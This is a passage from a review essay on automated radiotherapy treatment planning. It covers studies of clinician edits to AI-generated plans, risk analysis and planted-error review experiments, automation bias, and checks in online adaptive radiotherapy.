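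The 13 optional edits achieved much less. Planners mostly wanted to reduce the highest doses in the target, although these were already within the limit. They lowered the target's D2 by an average of 0.3 Gy, less than 1% of the prescription, and changed the mean heart and lung doses by no more than 0.02 Gy. Bakx and colleagues conclude that these edits had no clinical relevance and that planners need to learn which adjustments matter. RaySearch, which developed the model, funded the research. Both sides of the 2026 debate on minimising human intervention cite these results, one for the repaired plans and the other for the clinically irrelevant edits.

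Planners have more to adjust in head and neck cases. In *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues (2026) report on 78 patients with oropharyngeal cancer in Groningen. A planner spent about two hours refining each automatic plan, and the team kept both versions.

| Result in 78 patients | Automatic plan | After refinement |
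|---|---|---|
| Coverage goal met, main target | 71 patients | 73 patients |
| Coverage goal met, lymph node areas | 61 patients | 69 patients |
| Predicted risk of moderate or worse swallowing problems | 15.9% | 15.5% |
| Predicted risk of severe swallowing problems | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Predicted risk of moderate or worse dry mouth | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| Predicted risk of severe dry mouth | 10.6% | 10.5% |

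All four reductions in risk are statistically significant, but van Bruggen and colleagues think they are probably too small to matter clinically. If the risk model is right, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points spares one patient in 250 from moderate or worse swallowing problems. At two hours per plan, sparing that one patient takes about 500 hours of work.

The improvement in coverage is a better argument for refinement, since eight more patients met the goal for the lymph nodes, but the benefit is still hard to judge. Ten refined plans still missed a coverage goal, by at most half a percentage point, and the oncologist, planner and physicist who reviewed them accepted all ten. If the original plans missed by similarly small amounts, some of the corrections had little effect on the patient.

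The largest before-and-after comparison also found little to no improvement from human adjustments. *Manual plan refinement offers little to no improvement over knowledge-based automated plans* (Kaderka, Mundt and colleagues, 2018) covered 498 patients with lung, prostate, or head and neck treatments. Dosimetrists refined each automatic plan as they saw fit. But the researchers compared average doses for each kind of cancer, and an edit that mattered a great deal to a handful of patients would barely change such an average.

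### Studies in which manual work helped

In the debate by Cardenas and colleagues, Harms cites a prospective study of RapidPlan at a hospital where he used to work. Automatic plans were about as good as manual plans, and better than manual plans when planners intervened during the optimisation.

Assisted planning had a real advantage over manual planning, but this does not quite establish that the intervention improved the automatic plans. Suppose manual plans scored 70 on average, automatic plans 73 and assisted plans 75, and the study could reliably detect only differences of 4 points or more. It would find the automatic plans similar to the manual ones and the assisted plans better, although people had added only 2 points. Harms gives no scores, so it is unclear how much the manual work contributed.

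*The Use of Iterative Knowledge-Based Planning Dosimetry Methods*, a 2025 conference poster by Guida, Maidment and colleagues, directly compares automated plans with human-adjusted ones. It covers ten head and neck patients at the University of Kansas, with four plans for each. Four physicians ranked each patient's plans without knowing how they were made, giving 40 rankings. A scorecard based on a clinical trial's dose goals provided a second measure.

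| Kind of plan | Ranked first | Ranked last | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manual plan | 4 | 22 | 70.1% |
| Hospital's own knowledge-based model | 6 | 10 | 80.5% |
| Varian's public model, automatic | 7 | 8 | 80.6% |
| Varian's public model with manual help | 23 | 0 | 82.3% |

Physicians ranked the assisted version first more than three times as often as the fully automatic one and never ranked it last, which is the strongest evidence here that people can improve an automatic plan. The manual help added only 1.7 points to the score, however, compared with the 10.5 gained by switching from manual planning to Varian's automatic model. Rankings exaggerate small differences if everyone notices them, which may explain the contrast. Or the planners may have removed faults that the scorecard doesn't measure, such as a hot spot in an awkward place. The rankings cover only ten patients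 from one centre, so they need repeating elsewhere.

Oncologists may still want changes to an automated plan after a physicist has refined it. Thongsawad, Chamchod and colleagues (2024), in *Quality and mechanical efficiency of automated knowledge‐based planning for volumetric‐modulated arc therapy*, had medical physicists refine RapidPlan's output for 20 head and neck patients. The refined plans gave the inner ear much less dose than the original clinical plans did, with a mean of 21.3 instead of 28.8 Gy in the left cochlea, and were mechanically simpler than RapidPlan's unedited output. But three oncologists who reviewed the refined plans blind considered only nine acceptable without reservation. They would have preferred small changes to five others and required small changes to the remaining six.

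### Does an automatic start help a junior planner?

Shao, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Novel in-house knowledge-based automated planning system for lung cancer*, compared adjusting an automatic plan with planning from scratch. Their software predicts a dose for the new patient, finds the most similar dose in a database of 612 earlier plans, and reuses that plan's optimisation settings. Two junior dosimetrists each planned 26 patients whose automatic plans had missed the clinical criteria. They planned every patient twice, once by adjusting the automatic plan's settings and once from scratch. They started with the automatic plan for half the patients and from scratch for the other half, then switched methods four weeks later. This crossover design largely removes the practice effect that complicates Scaggion's results.

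When they started from an automated plan, both dosimetrists fitted the high dose more closely to the target than when they planned from scratch, and the share of the heart receiving at least 60 Gy fell from about 5% to just under 4%. One dosimetrist's plans also exposed more of the lungs to low doses, with 42.0% receiving at least 5 Gy, up from 38.3%.

These figures show that an automatic draft can help an inexperienced planner, but not how much the planner improved the draft. Shao and colleagues compared the edited plans only with plans made from scratch, not with the unedited automatic ones. Each dosimetrist could run the optimiser only once per plan, which is unrealistic and may often not have been enough. One dosimetrist's edited plans still gave the spinal cord an average maximum dose of 46.3 Gy, above the department's limit of 45 Gy.

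### Three kinds of edit

These studies seem to conflict partly because they count all edits alike. An edit can correct a defect, fit the plan to the patient's circumstances, or reflect the editor's preference, and the argument for allowing it differs in each case.

A plan has a defect if it misses a mandatory goal that another plan could meet, or if it is not Pareto-optimal. In *Independent knowledge-based treatment planning QA*, Janssen, Kusters and colleagues (2019) checked automatic prostate plans from clinical use against an independent prediction and flagged 8% of the plans in one group and 25% in another. Replanning improved every flagged plan without compromising the other dose measures, so it required no trade-off between organs.

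Recurring defects are better fixed in the software than one patient at a time. In Eindhoven, the six plans that staff replaced by hand all covered the target too poorly. Four came from the five patients who needed a higher beam energy, generally because their target was large. Bakx and colleagues suggest separate settings for such patients. *A multi-centre evaluation of deep learning based radiotherapy planning* supports adjusting the settings. Automatic breast plans at four hospitals met fewer goals than the clinical plans with the initial settings, but did about as well after the researchers tuned the settings on patients from all four.

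Some defects also start before planning, in the contours. van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, tested a workflow in which software draws the contours and makes the plan. Without human changes, 43% of the plans met every goal. Correcting the target contour changed the plan but correcting the organ contours did not, so a clinician with only a few minutes would do better to use them on the target contour.

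The second kind of edit depends on information about the patient that the planner never received. Harms gives the example of a patient with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. Sparing the lungs may then matter more than sparing other organs, and the clinician can shift the optimisation goals accordingly. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem in a separate test of 96 automatic plans, where one plan met every dose criterion but did not give one lung the individual protection the patient needed.

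An edit of this kind deliberately makes another goal worse, so a standard score may count it as a mistake. Suppose a scorecard awards one point for each gray spared in the lungs or the heart. An edit that lowers the lung dose by 2 Gy and raises the heart dose by 3 Gy reduces the score by one point. If a gray in this patient's lungs matters three times as much as a gray in the heart, the same edit is worth $3 \times 2 - 3 = 3$ points. *Bridging Access Gaps in Radiotherapy* acknowledges that scorecards ignore individual goals that may require departures from the standard limits. Nelms and Scaggion both used fixed scores, which suit a comparison of skill but cannot give a planner credit for knowing the patient.

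The remaining edits are matters of taste, where clinicians with the same information about the same patient want different things. The optional edits in Eindhoven were probably of this kind, since Bakx and colleagues note that the wish to fine-tune doses already within the permitted range depends strongly on the observer. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, from the same hospital, the two oncologists who often preferred automatic plans praised how well the full prescribed dose covered the target, while the one who never preferred them looked at coverage by 95% of that dose. An edit made to please one oncologist could easily displease another.

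### How much disagreement is taste?

Gronberg and colleagues found that 83% of flagged organs were flagged by only one of the three physicians, which suggests that taste plays a large part in the changes physicians request. A different physician would have made mostly different requests.

But the 83% needs a comparison with chance. If each physician flags a share $p$ of all organs at random, the proportion of flagged organs with exactly one flag is

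$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{1-(1-p)^3}$$

For $p = 0.16$ this gives 83%, so physicians who flagged about one organ in six would have agreed no more often than chance predicts. For $p = 0.05$ it gives 95%, so an observed 83% would mean that they agreed more often than chance predicts. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether the physicians had a weak shared standard or none.

A request made by only one physician may also be right, since that physician may have spotted a defect that two others missed. Planners can test this by trying to lower the dose to the organ in question and seeing what else gets worse.

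Agreement appears to be better when judging whether a plan has a fault. In *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance*, physicians confirmed that most of the head and neck plans a model had flagged were deficient, although the physicians' preferences varied. Cagni and colleagues (2021) found that observers' quality scores for head and neck plans differed substantially but agreed best for high-quality automatic plans, perhaps because plans without obvious faults give observers less to disagree about.

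Physicians' individual preferences may also be weaker than they look. *Physician-specific preferences yield minor differences in knowledge-based planning generated plans*, by Kaderka, Dogan and Bossart, compared head and neck models trained separately on the plans of two physicians, with 101 patients for each, with models trained on a mixture. As the title indicates, the resulting plans differed little. The two physicians may have wanted similar things, or each may have asked for different changes from one patient to the next, which the model averaged out. In the second case, a request for an edit would be a poor guide to what the same physician would want next week.

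### A study that could separate the three

A suitable study would save every automatic plan before anyone edited it and ask the editor to record what to change and why. Researchers would then run an optimiser on each request, and if it could make the improvement without compromising any other planning goal, they would conclude that the automatic plan had a defect.

The remaining edits involve a trade-off. For these, other clinicians would compare the original and edited plans without knowing which was which. Half of them, chosen at random, would read the patient's medical history first, and the other half would see only the scan, the contours and the doses. Some would judge the same pair again a few weeks later.

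| Reason for the edit | Can an optimiser deliver it at no cost? | Reviewers without the history | Reviewers with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Usually | Prefer the edited plan | Prefer the edited plan |
| Patient's circumstances | No | Divided, or prefer the original | Prefer the edited plan |
| Taste | No | Divided | Divided |

The repeated judgements would show whether a preference is at least stable. The reviewers should come from several hospitals, because a preference shared by a whole department would look like a standard. The table makes an exception for mandatory goals, because an edit that makes a plan meet one again corrects a defect, even if another organ must receive more dose.

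None of the studies above does all of this. Bakx, van Bruggen and Kaderka compared plans before and after editing, but did not test whether each edit suited the particular patient. Janssen and colleagues tested for defects by replanning, which covers only one of the three kinds. Guida and colleagues had several physicians rank assisted and unassisted plans for the same patients, and could have come closest by adding the reasons for each change and the patients' histories.

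Edits for a patient's circumstances may also be too rare to appear in small studies. Shao and colleagues mention one such case among 96 automatic plans. If one patient in 100 needs such an edit, a study of 50 patients has a 61% chance of including none ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). Researchers could then conclude that editing plans which meet every goal is a waste of time. They could avoid this by recruiting patients with lung disease, bowel disease or earlier radiation to the same region, and analysing them separately.

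## Can reviewers catch a faulty automated plan?

Most of the defects described so far were weaknesses in the dose distribution, but an automated plan can also contain more basic errors. It may treat the wrong side of the body, follow the wrong prescription, or leave too small a margin around the target, and still look good. Oncologists and physicists are supposed to catch such errors before treatment. Researchers have tested how often they do, mostly by planting errors in plans and asking physicists to review them.

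### Scoring what could go wrong

Failure modes and effects analysis is a method for ranking possible errors before they happen. A team lists every step of a process, the ways in which each step could fail (the failure modes), and the possible causes. It then scores each cause from 1 to 10 for severity ($S$), for likelihood of occurrence ($O$), and for detectability ($D$), where a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. The product is called the risk priority number:

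$$\text{risk} = S \times O \times D$$

In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) applied the method to the Radiation Planning Assistant, the software that ARCHERY later tested. They analysed a version that plans cervical cancer treatments with four fixed beams. They divided the process into 30 steps, from the CT scan to the physician's approval, and found 68 failure modes with 113 causes. They took the likelihood of some algorithm failures from tests on about 500 patient scans and estimated the other likelihoods.

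The table shows some of the highest scores. The isocentre is the point around which the treatment machine rotates, and the software locates it from three markers on the patient's skin.

| Failure | Cause | S | O | D | Risk | Risk with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isocentre in the wrong place | Other markers in the scan | 9 | 7 | 8 | 504 | 315 |
| Beam opening in the wrong place | Algorithm error | 7 | 10 | 6 | 420 | 280 |
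| No thorough review by the physician | Human error | 10 | 3 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Isocentre in the wrong place | Algorithm error | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 | 144 |
| Scan too narrow for the patient | Human error | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 | 240 |
| Prescription wrongly left at the default | Human error | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 | 252 |

The team designed three kinds of safeguard. The first repeats a step with another algorithm that works differently. For example, the main algorithm looks for bright markers near the skin, while the other looks for three bright objects that form a triangle. If their results differ, the software flags the plan for a person to review. The second compares settings, such as the size of the beam opening, with their expected values. The third guides people through specific manual checks, such as confirming that the scan covers the whole width of the patient.

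These safeguards lowered the average risk score from 91 to 68, and the number of causes scoring 200 or more from 15 to 7. They worked best against algorithm errors, so user errors made up a larger share of the remaining risk. Human error caused three of the ten highest risks without the safeguards. With them, it caused five, and another involved staff sharing a login. The safeguards did not address a careless physician review or a prescription wrongly left at the default. Kisling and colleagues therefore recommend training users in how the software can fail, keeping the full manual review by physicians and physicists, and automating some of the checks.

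The scores are judgements, and the reduction in risk is a forecast that relies on figures nobody had measured. The team assumed that a "very effective" safeguard would leave 20% of the previously undetected failures undetected, and a "moderately effective" one 50%. Multiplying the scores can also rank failures oddly. A badly placed beam opening ranks above a missing physician review because it happens more often, even though the missing review has the highest possible severity score.

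Later analyses also found the greatest risk in the steps where people interact with software. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, a broader analysis of the same planner identified 290 failure modes, and the largest group concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragan-Montero and colleagues (2025) asked eight European centres to score the risks of an imaginary workflow in which people's only task was to review the result at the end. On a scale from 0 to 1, the manual review had an average risk of 0.46, automatic contouring 0.44, automatic planning 0.25, and the software coordinating the steps 0.07. The workflow deliberately contained no automatic checks, so the manual review was the only safeguard against errors, which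 probably raised its score.

De Kerf and colleagues also say that reviewers most need to find "mid-level" errors, which are dangerous and can be missed. Large errors are easy to see, and small ones do little harm.

### The checklist experiments

Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, measured how many errors reviewers found in plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant and tested whether a checklist helped. They planted five kinds of error: treatment of the wrong side, a misplaced isocentre, a misplaced reference point, a target that did not match the intended treatment, and a wrongly scaled dose.

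In the first experiment, eight physicists at MD Anderson, each with at least two years of clinical experience, reviewed ten plans in their usual way. Five of the plans contained an error. After a two-week break, they used a 90-item checklist to review ten different plans with a similar mix of errors. Most found the list too long and repetitive, so the researchers cut it to 18 items about ways the automatic planner can fail.

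The second experiment tested the short list on 14 senior physics residents (physicists in clinical training) from several American programmes. Each reviewed ten plans, again with errors in five. Six residents used the list and eight did not.

| Reviewers | Errors found without a checklist | Errors found with a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Residents | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

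The improvement was statistically significant for the physicists (p = 0.02) but not for the residents (p = 0.08). The paper reports an average of 2.9 errors per resident without a checklist, but its total of 21 errors among eight residents gives an average of 2.6.

Physicists most often missed the wrongly scaled dose, which only 25% found without the checklist and 75% found with it. Half of the physicists noticed the wrong target without the checklist, and all did with it. None of the residents without the checklist found the wrong target, and only one of the six with it did. Nealon and colleagues attribute this to inexperience, since the outlines of lymph node regions are hard to judge by eye. Reviewers were best at finding misplaced isocentres and reference points, which are somewhat particular to this planner and which its printed report shows clearly.

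It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the checklist. All the physicists used it in their second round, after they had already reviewed ten of these plans, and the second set may have been easier. The residents' experiment avoided this problem by assigning people at random, but some of those assigned to the checklist dropped out, and those who finished may have been more diligent. Both groups were also small.

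Half the plans contained errors, far more than any clinic would see. Reviewers may look less carefully after approving a hundred sound plans in a row than when they keep finding errors, so detection rates in a clinic could be lower. Nealon and colleagues also do not report how often reviewers raised false alarms, so a checklist that only made people more suspicious would look like a success. Most participants spent less than half an hour on each plan, which is still much longer than clinicians have when the patient is already on the treatment couch.

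### Why detection rates cannot simply be multiplied

Reviewers miss many errors in conventional plans too. Nealon and colleagues cite a study by Gopan and colleagues, in which physics review caught 67% of 113 errors, and one by Ford and colleagues, in which it caught 63% of errors. In Ford's study, all the checks together caught 97%. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* reports that reaching 97% takes seven layers of checking, and that every layer except physics review catches less than half of the errors.

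The physicists' rate of 68% without a checklist is close to these figures. But the studies used different errors, so this does not show that automated plans are as easy to check as manual ones. Nealon and colleagues take the higher rates with a checklist as a sign that the planner's reports are clear, but their reviewers had help that the reviewers of conventional plans may not have had.

Suppose that 200 faulty plans reach review. At a detection rate of 68%, 64 of them pass. At 88%, 24 pass, and at 97%, 6 pass. Three reviewers who each catch 68% might seem to do as well as Ford's full set of checks, since

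$$200 \times 0.32^3 \approx 7$$

But this calculation assumes that the reviewers miss different errors. Suppose instead that 40 of the 200 plans contain an error that no reviewer can see, and that each reviewer catches 85% of the other 160. Each reviewer still catches 68% overall (136 of 200). After three reviews, the number of faulty plans that pass is

$$40 + 160 \times 0.15^3 \approx 41$$

This is about six times as many as the first calculation predicts, and a fourth reviewer of the same kind would hardly change the number. To lower it, a hospital needs a different kind of check. Xia and colleagues recommend several layers of review for high-risk items, involving staff across the department.

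### A wrong margin that meets every goal

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, found an error that is very hard to detect. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant that contours and plans prostate treatments by itself after the user enters the prescription, the regions to treat and the safety margins. The margin around the prostate should have been 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, but in four of the 20 cases the researchers entered 3 mm on all sides.

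The software then planned for a target that was too small, and the plans met their coverage goals for that target. For the correct target, the median D98 was 56.2 Gy for the prostate, below the required 57 Gy, and 41.8 Gy for the pelvic lymph nodes, below the required 44.65 Gy. Neither a dose-volume histogram of the planned target nor a recalculation of the dose with other software would show this, because the error is in the target rather than the dose calculation.

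Five physicists reviewed the plans in RayStation. They had the clinic's standard prescription and margins in front of them, but not the form with the values that the user had entered. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions without raising a single false alarm. (The paper lists two wrong prescriptions in one place and three in another, so the 80% is approximate.)

Two physicists never commented on the margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but they also rejected many correct margins.

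| Physicist | Wrong margins found | Correct margins flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| Second | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| Third | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
| Fourth and fifth | 0 of 4 | 0 of 16 |

The first physicist flagged 18 of the 20 plans, including all four with wrong margins. Picking 18 plans at random would include all four 63% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the physicist could tell a wrong margin from a correct one. The third physicist did better, flagging ten plans that included all four, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

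Two of the three had measured the margins by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions. The other had rebuilt them in RayStation, but different planning systems expand a contour slightly differently, so correct margins can look wrong. To help, the researchers put "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" in the target's name in half the cases, but the physicists appear to have overlooked these labels. Adding a 5 mm reference outline did not help either.

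Court and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot rely on physics review to find this error. They suggest setting each hospital's usual margins as defaults and warning users when they change one, and they are building both into the software. The study is small and from a single institution, but its conclusion is convincing because five trained people did badly even with the correct margins in front of them.

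Improving a form can help reviewers more than asking them to be careful. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), four oncology residents compared prescriptions with the planner's request forms, without knowing that some forms contained errors. They caught 75% of the errors. Two residents missed the wrong choice of lymph nodes, which the form showed in a dense list. After the team rearranged the form, five new residents caught every error.

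In the same tests, reviewers' confidence did not reliably reflect their performance. One radiation therapist named every error in a set of CT scans aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans, yet rated their confidence in having done the task correctly at 5 out of 5. Physicists who checked uploaded contours did not notice that ten slices of a target were missing, but their average confidence rating was 4.

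### When people defer to the software

Reviewers may also miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over one's own correct judgement. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians changed a correct decision to follow the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

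Other experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
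|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the results show how people react to advice they are told comes from AI, not how any real product performs.

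Training in AI does not reliably stop clinicians from being misled by faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version gave some deliberately wrong advice scored significantly lower. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the other.

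Distrust does not reliably stop clinicians from accepting faulty recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. However, the same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice and relied more on correct than on incorrect advice.

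The closest evidence from radiotherapy concerns contours. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, had two oncologists outline the prostate and nearby organs in 15 patients by hand and then, two months later, correct outlines made by software. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 by hand to 0.89 with the software. But the corrected outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no closer than the hand-drawn ones to a reference drawn by three experts.

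The oncologists may have shown automation bias by accepting parts of the software's outline that they would have drawn differently, or they may have judged the remaining differences too small to correct. In either case, two people who start from the same automatic draft can agree because of the draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is correct. For the same reason, a second reviewer of an automated plan adds less protection.

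### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors did considerably better in a realistic simulation of intensive care. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose the doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

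For each patient, the doctor first examined the evidence and chose doses of two drugs. A screen then displayed recommendations, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had written them in the style of a reinforcement-learning system for sepsis. The doctor could change the doses, and then said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of at least one drug.

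The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to rejection. Junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, changed from stopping unsafe treatment to allowing it.

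Explanations did not seem to help. The screen showed four kinds, including the factors that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 of the doctors looked (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, against 704), but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real effect. The doctors rated the explanations as useful overall, but their ratings of each kind were unrelated to how much they looked at it.

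Doctors can also improve on advice that is merely poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex cases, with advice from a system known to do badly in such cases. Physicians who got simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the advice.

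These results are much better than the radiologists', perhaps partly because of the type of error. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses that most specialists would recognise as inappropriate. The doctors were also under no time pressure. A mammogram in the wrong category and a 3 mm margin are both closer to the mid-level errors that worry De Kerf and colleagues.

### Losing the skill to judge

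To recognise a poor plan, a reviewer must know what a good one looks like, and planners have traditionally learned this by making plans. The centres in De Kerf's study feared that staff who stop planning by hand will become worse at spotting poor automatic plans. Unlike automation bias, this loss of skill would also affect people when they work without the software.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become bowel cancer. *Augmentation or erosion* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues at Polish hospitals that had introduced AI to help find them. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth. However, the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients or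 other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the fall.

There is no comparable measurement for radiotherapy planning. The risk is plausible, but to know whether it is real, a hospital would have to test its planners now and repeat the test in a few years. The test could use planted errors like those in the checklist experiments.

### Does shaping a plan help people find errors?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people who shape a plan detect more errors than people who only approve it. If they do, that would be an argument for clinician control even where the plans they shape are no better than the automatic ones.

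In the sepsis simulation, every doctor chose a dose before seeing the recommendation, so they had something to compare it with. An oncologist who has moved the sliders is in a similar position, knowing roughly how low the rectum dose can go and what gets worse elsewhere in the plan as it falls. Having this comparison may help reviewers catch a faulty plan, but the simulation cannot show whether it helped the doctors, because all of them chose first.

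However, involving physicians more in the reasoning does not automatically lead to better decisions. Sivaraman's experiment compared kinds of advice that left more or less of the reasoning to the physician. Physicians chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions with a less prescriptive kind of advice, compared with 56.3% with simple recommendations.

Shaping a plan would probably help reviewers catch some errors but not others. Someone who has explored the trade-offs should notice an organ receiving unnecessary dose. But the sliders do not show whether the margin, the isocentre or the prescription is correct, and a person who entered the wrong margin would bring the same mistake to the final review. Involvement could also make people less critical, as when some participants in the Australian brachytherapy study became more favourable towards an experimental treatment after using the interactive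 tool.

To test this directly, researchers would plant errors before planning begins and randomly assign clinicians either to navigate or only to approve. They would count false alarms as well as detections, and report trade-off errors separately from set-up errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 78% in the share of faulty plans caught, they would need about 305 faulty plans in each group. If only one plan in 20 were faulty, which is probably still more than in a clinic, each group would have to review about 6,100 plans. This is why researchers put errors into so many of their test plans, although it makes the results less realistic.

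### Automatic checks

Software can apply the same check to every plan without lapses from fatigue or distraction. The simplest checks compare a plan's settings with the prescription and the hospital's rules. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* reports that in the six months after one department introduced such a tool, physicists reviewing the plans found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose and over 70% fewer involving bolus, a material placed on the skin to raise the dose near the surface. But the total number of errors per day hardly changed, and prescription errors remained common because staff still copied prescriptions by hand from another document.

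Other software judges a plan's quality. *Automated prospective quality assurance of tumor segmentation* describes a system for a prostate cancer trial in the Netherlands and Belgium, in which patients get an extra dose to the visible tumour. One model checks the contours by estimating the tumour's location from MRI scans. Another uses the anatomy to predict the highest minimum tumour dose that a plan could achieve. Among 134 patients treated between 2023 and 2025, the system led to recommendations for new contours in three cases and a new plan in ten. Such checks proved practical across 11 hospitals, with an answer usually on the same or the next working day, but the results do not establish how many deficient plans the system missed.

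An automatic check can fail in the same cases as the automated planner. A check based on predictions from AIRT's own training plans would have this weakness. For this reason, the second algorithm in Kisling's safeguards works differently from the first, but different algorithms can still fail on the same input. Wires and other markers in the scan can cause errors in both methods of finding the isocentre, which is why that failure kept the highest risk score.

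An automated check for wrong margins should be feasible. Court and colleagues think it reasonable to expect planning systems to agree to within 1 mm, and the errors they planted were as large as 3 mm. Software could rebuild the correct margin and flag any difference over 1 mm, without the measuring difficulties that kept the physicists from catching the errors. Ordinary code can also find the contradictory goals that planning agents often missed.

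A check has to get the correct value from a source other than the form that may contain the error. This is easy for a standard margin, but much harder when the patient needs something unusual. Suppose an oncologist intends a lower dose for a patient who has already had radiation, but the person filling in the form leaves the prescription at the default. Software that compares the plan with typical values will find nothing wrong, because the default is the typical value. Kisling and colleagues point out that a manual check may easily miss the error for the same reason. To catch it, a reviewer would need a separate record of what the oncologist intended.

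## What control is left when a plan must be chosen in minutes?

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff check the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch, whereas in most radiotherapy they finish checking it before the patient arrives. At each session, the machine takes a new scan, software redraws the organs and the target and calculates a new plan, and staff decide within minutes whether to deliver it.

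Conventional treatment uses one plan, made from one scan, for up to several weeks. During that time the bladder fills differently each day, gas moves through the bowel, and tumours may shrink. A plan made for the day's anatomy can cover the target with a smaller safety margin. There is still little evidence of how much patients benefit. *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Shirai, Kishi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 studies of adaptation based on cone-beam CT, a scan that the treatment machine takes. It assessed 12 that reported patient outcomes, and only one of those was a randomised trial.

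### One session on Ethos

Varian's Ethos system has been in clinical use since 2020. Before the first session, a planner makes a reference plan and a ranked list of dose goals, and the oncologist approves both. Each session then follows the steps below. Ray, Harms and colleagues (2026) explain in *Best Practice* which settings can still be changed.

| Step | What happens | What staff can still change |
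|---|---|---|
| First scan | The machine scans the patient on the couch | Position and image settings |
| Organ review | Software outlines the organs near the target | Organ contours |
| Target review | Software adapts the target to the day's anatomy or copies it unchanged | Target contours, but not the formula for the margin |
| Plan generation | Software produces two plans | Nothing: goals, priorities and beam arrangement are fixed |
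| Plan selection | Staff compare the two plans | Which plan to deliver |
| Dose check | Separate software recalculates the dose | Whether to go ahead |
| Second scan | Staff check that the anatomy has not moved | Couch position; anything else means starting again |

The two plans are the scheduled plan, which is the reference plan recalculated on the day's anatomy, and the adapted plan, which is newly optimised using the same ranked goals. The normalisation rule, which sets how the whole dose is scaled at the end, is also fixed. For example, the dose may be scaled until 95% of the target receives the full prescription.

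Clinicians therefore set the goals and their priorities before treatment begins. During a session, they can choose between only two plans and can edit a plan only by redrawing contours. *Intra-adaptational changes in online adaptive radiotherapy* (2025) points out that the reference plan will probably never be delivered as approved, because the patient's anatomy will never exactly match the planning scan again. So the oncologist's approval of the reference plan matters mainly because it approves the goal list, which will shape every later plan.

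### How the goal list shapes every session

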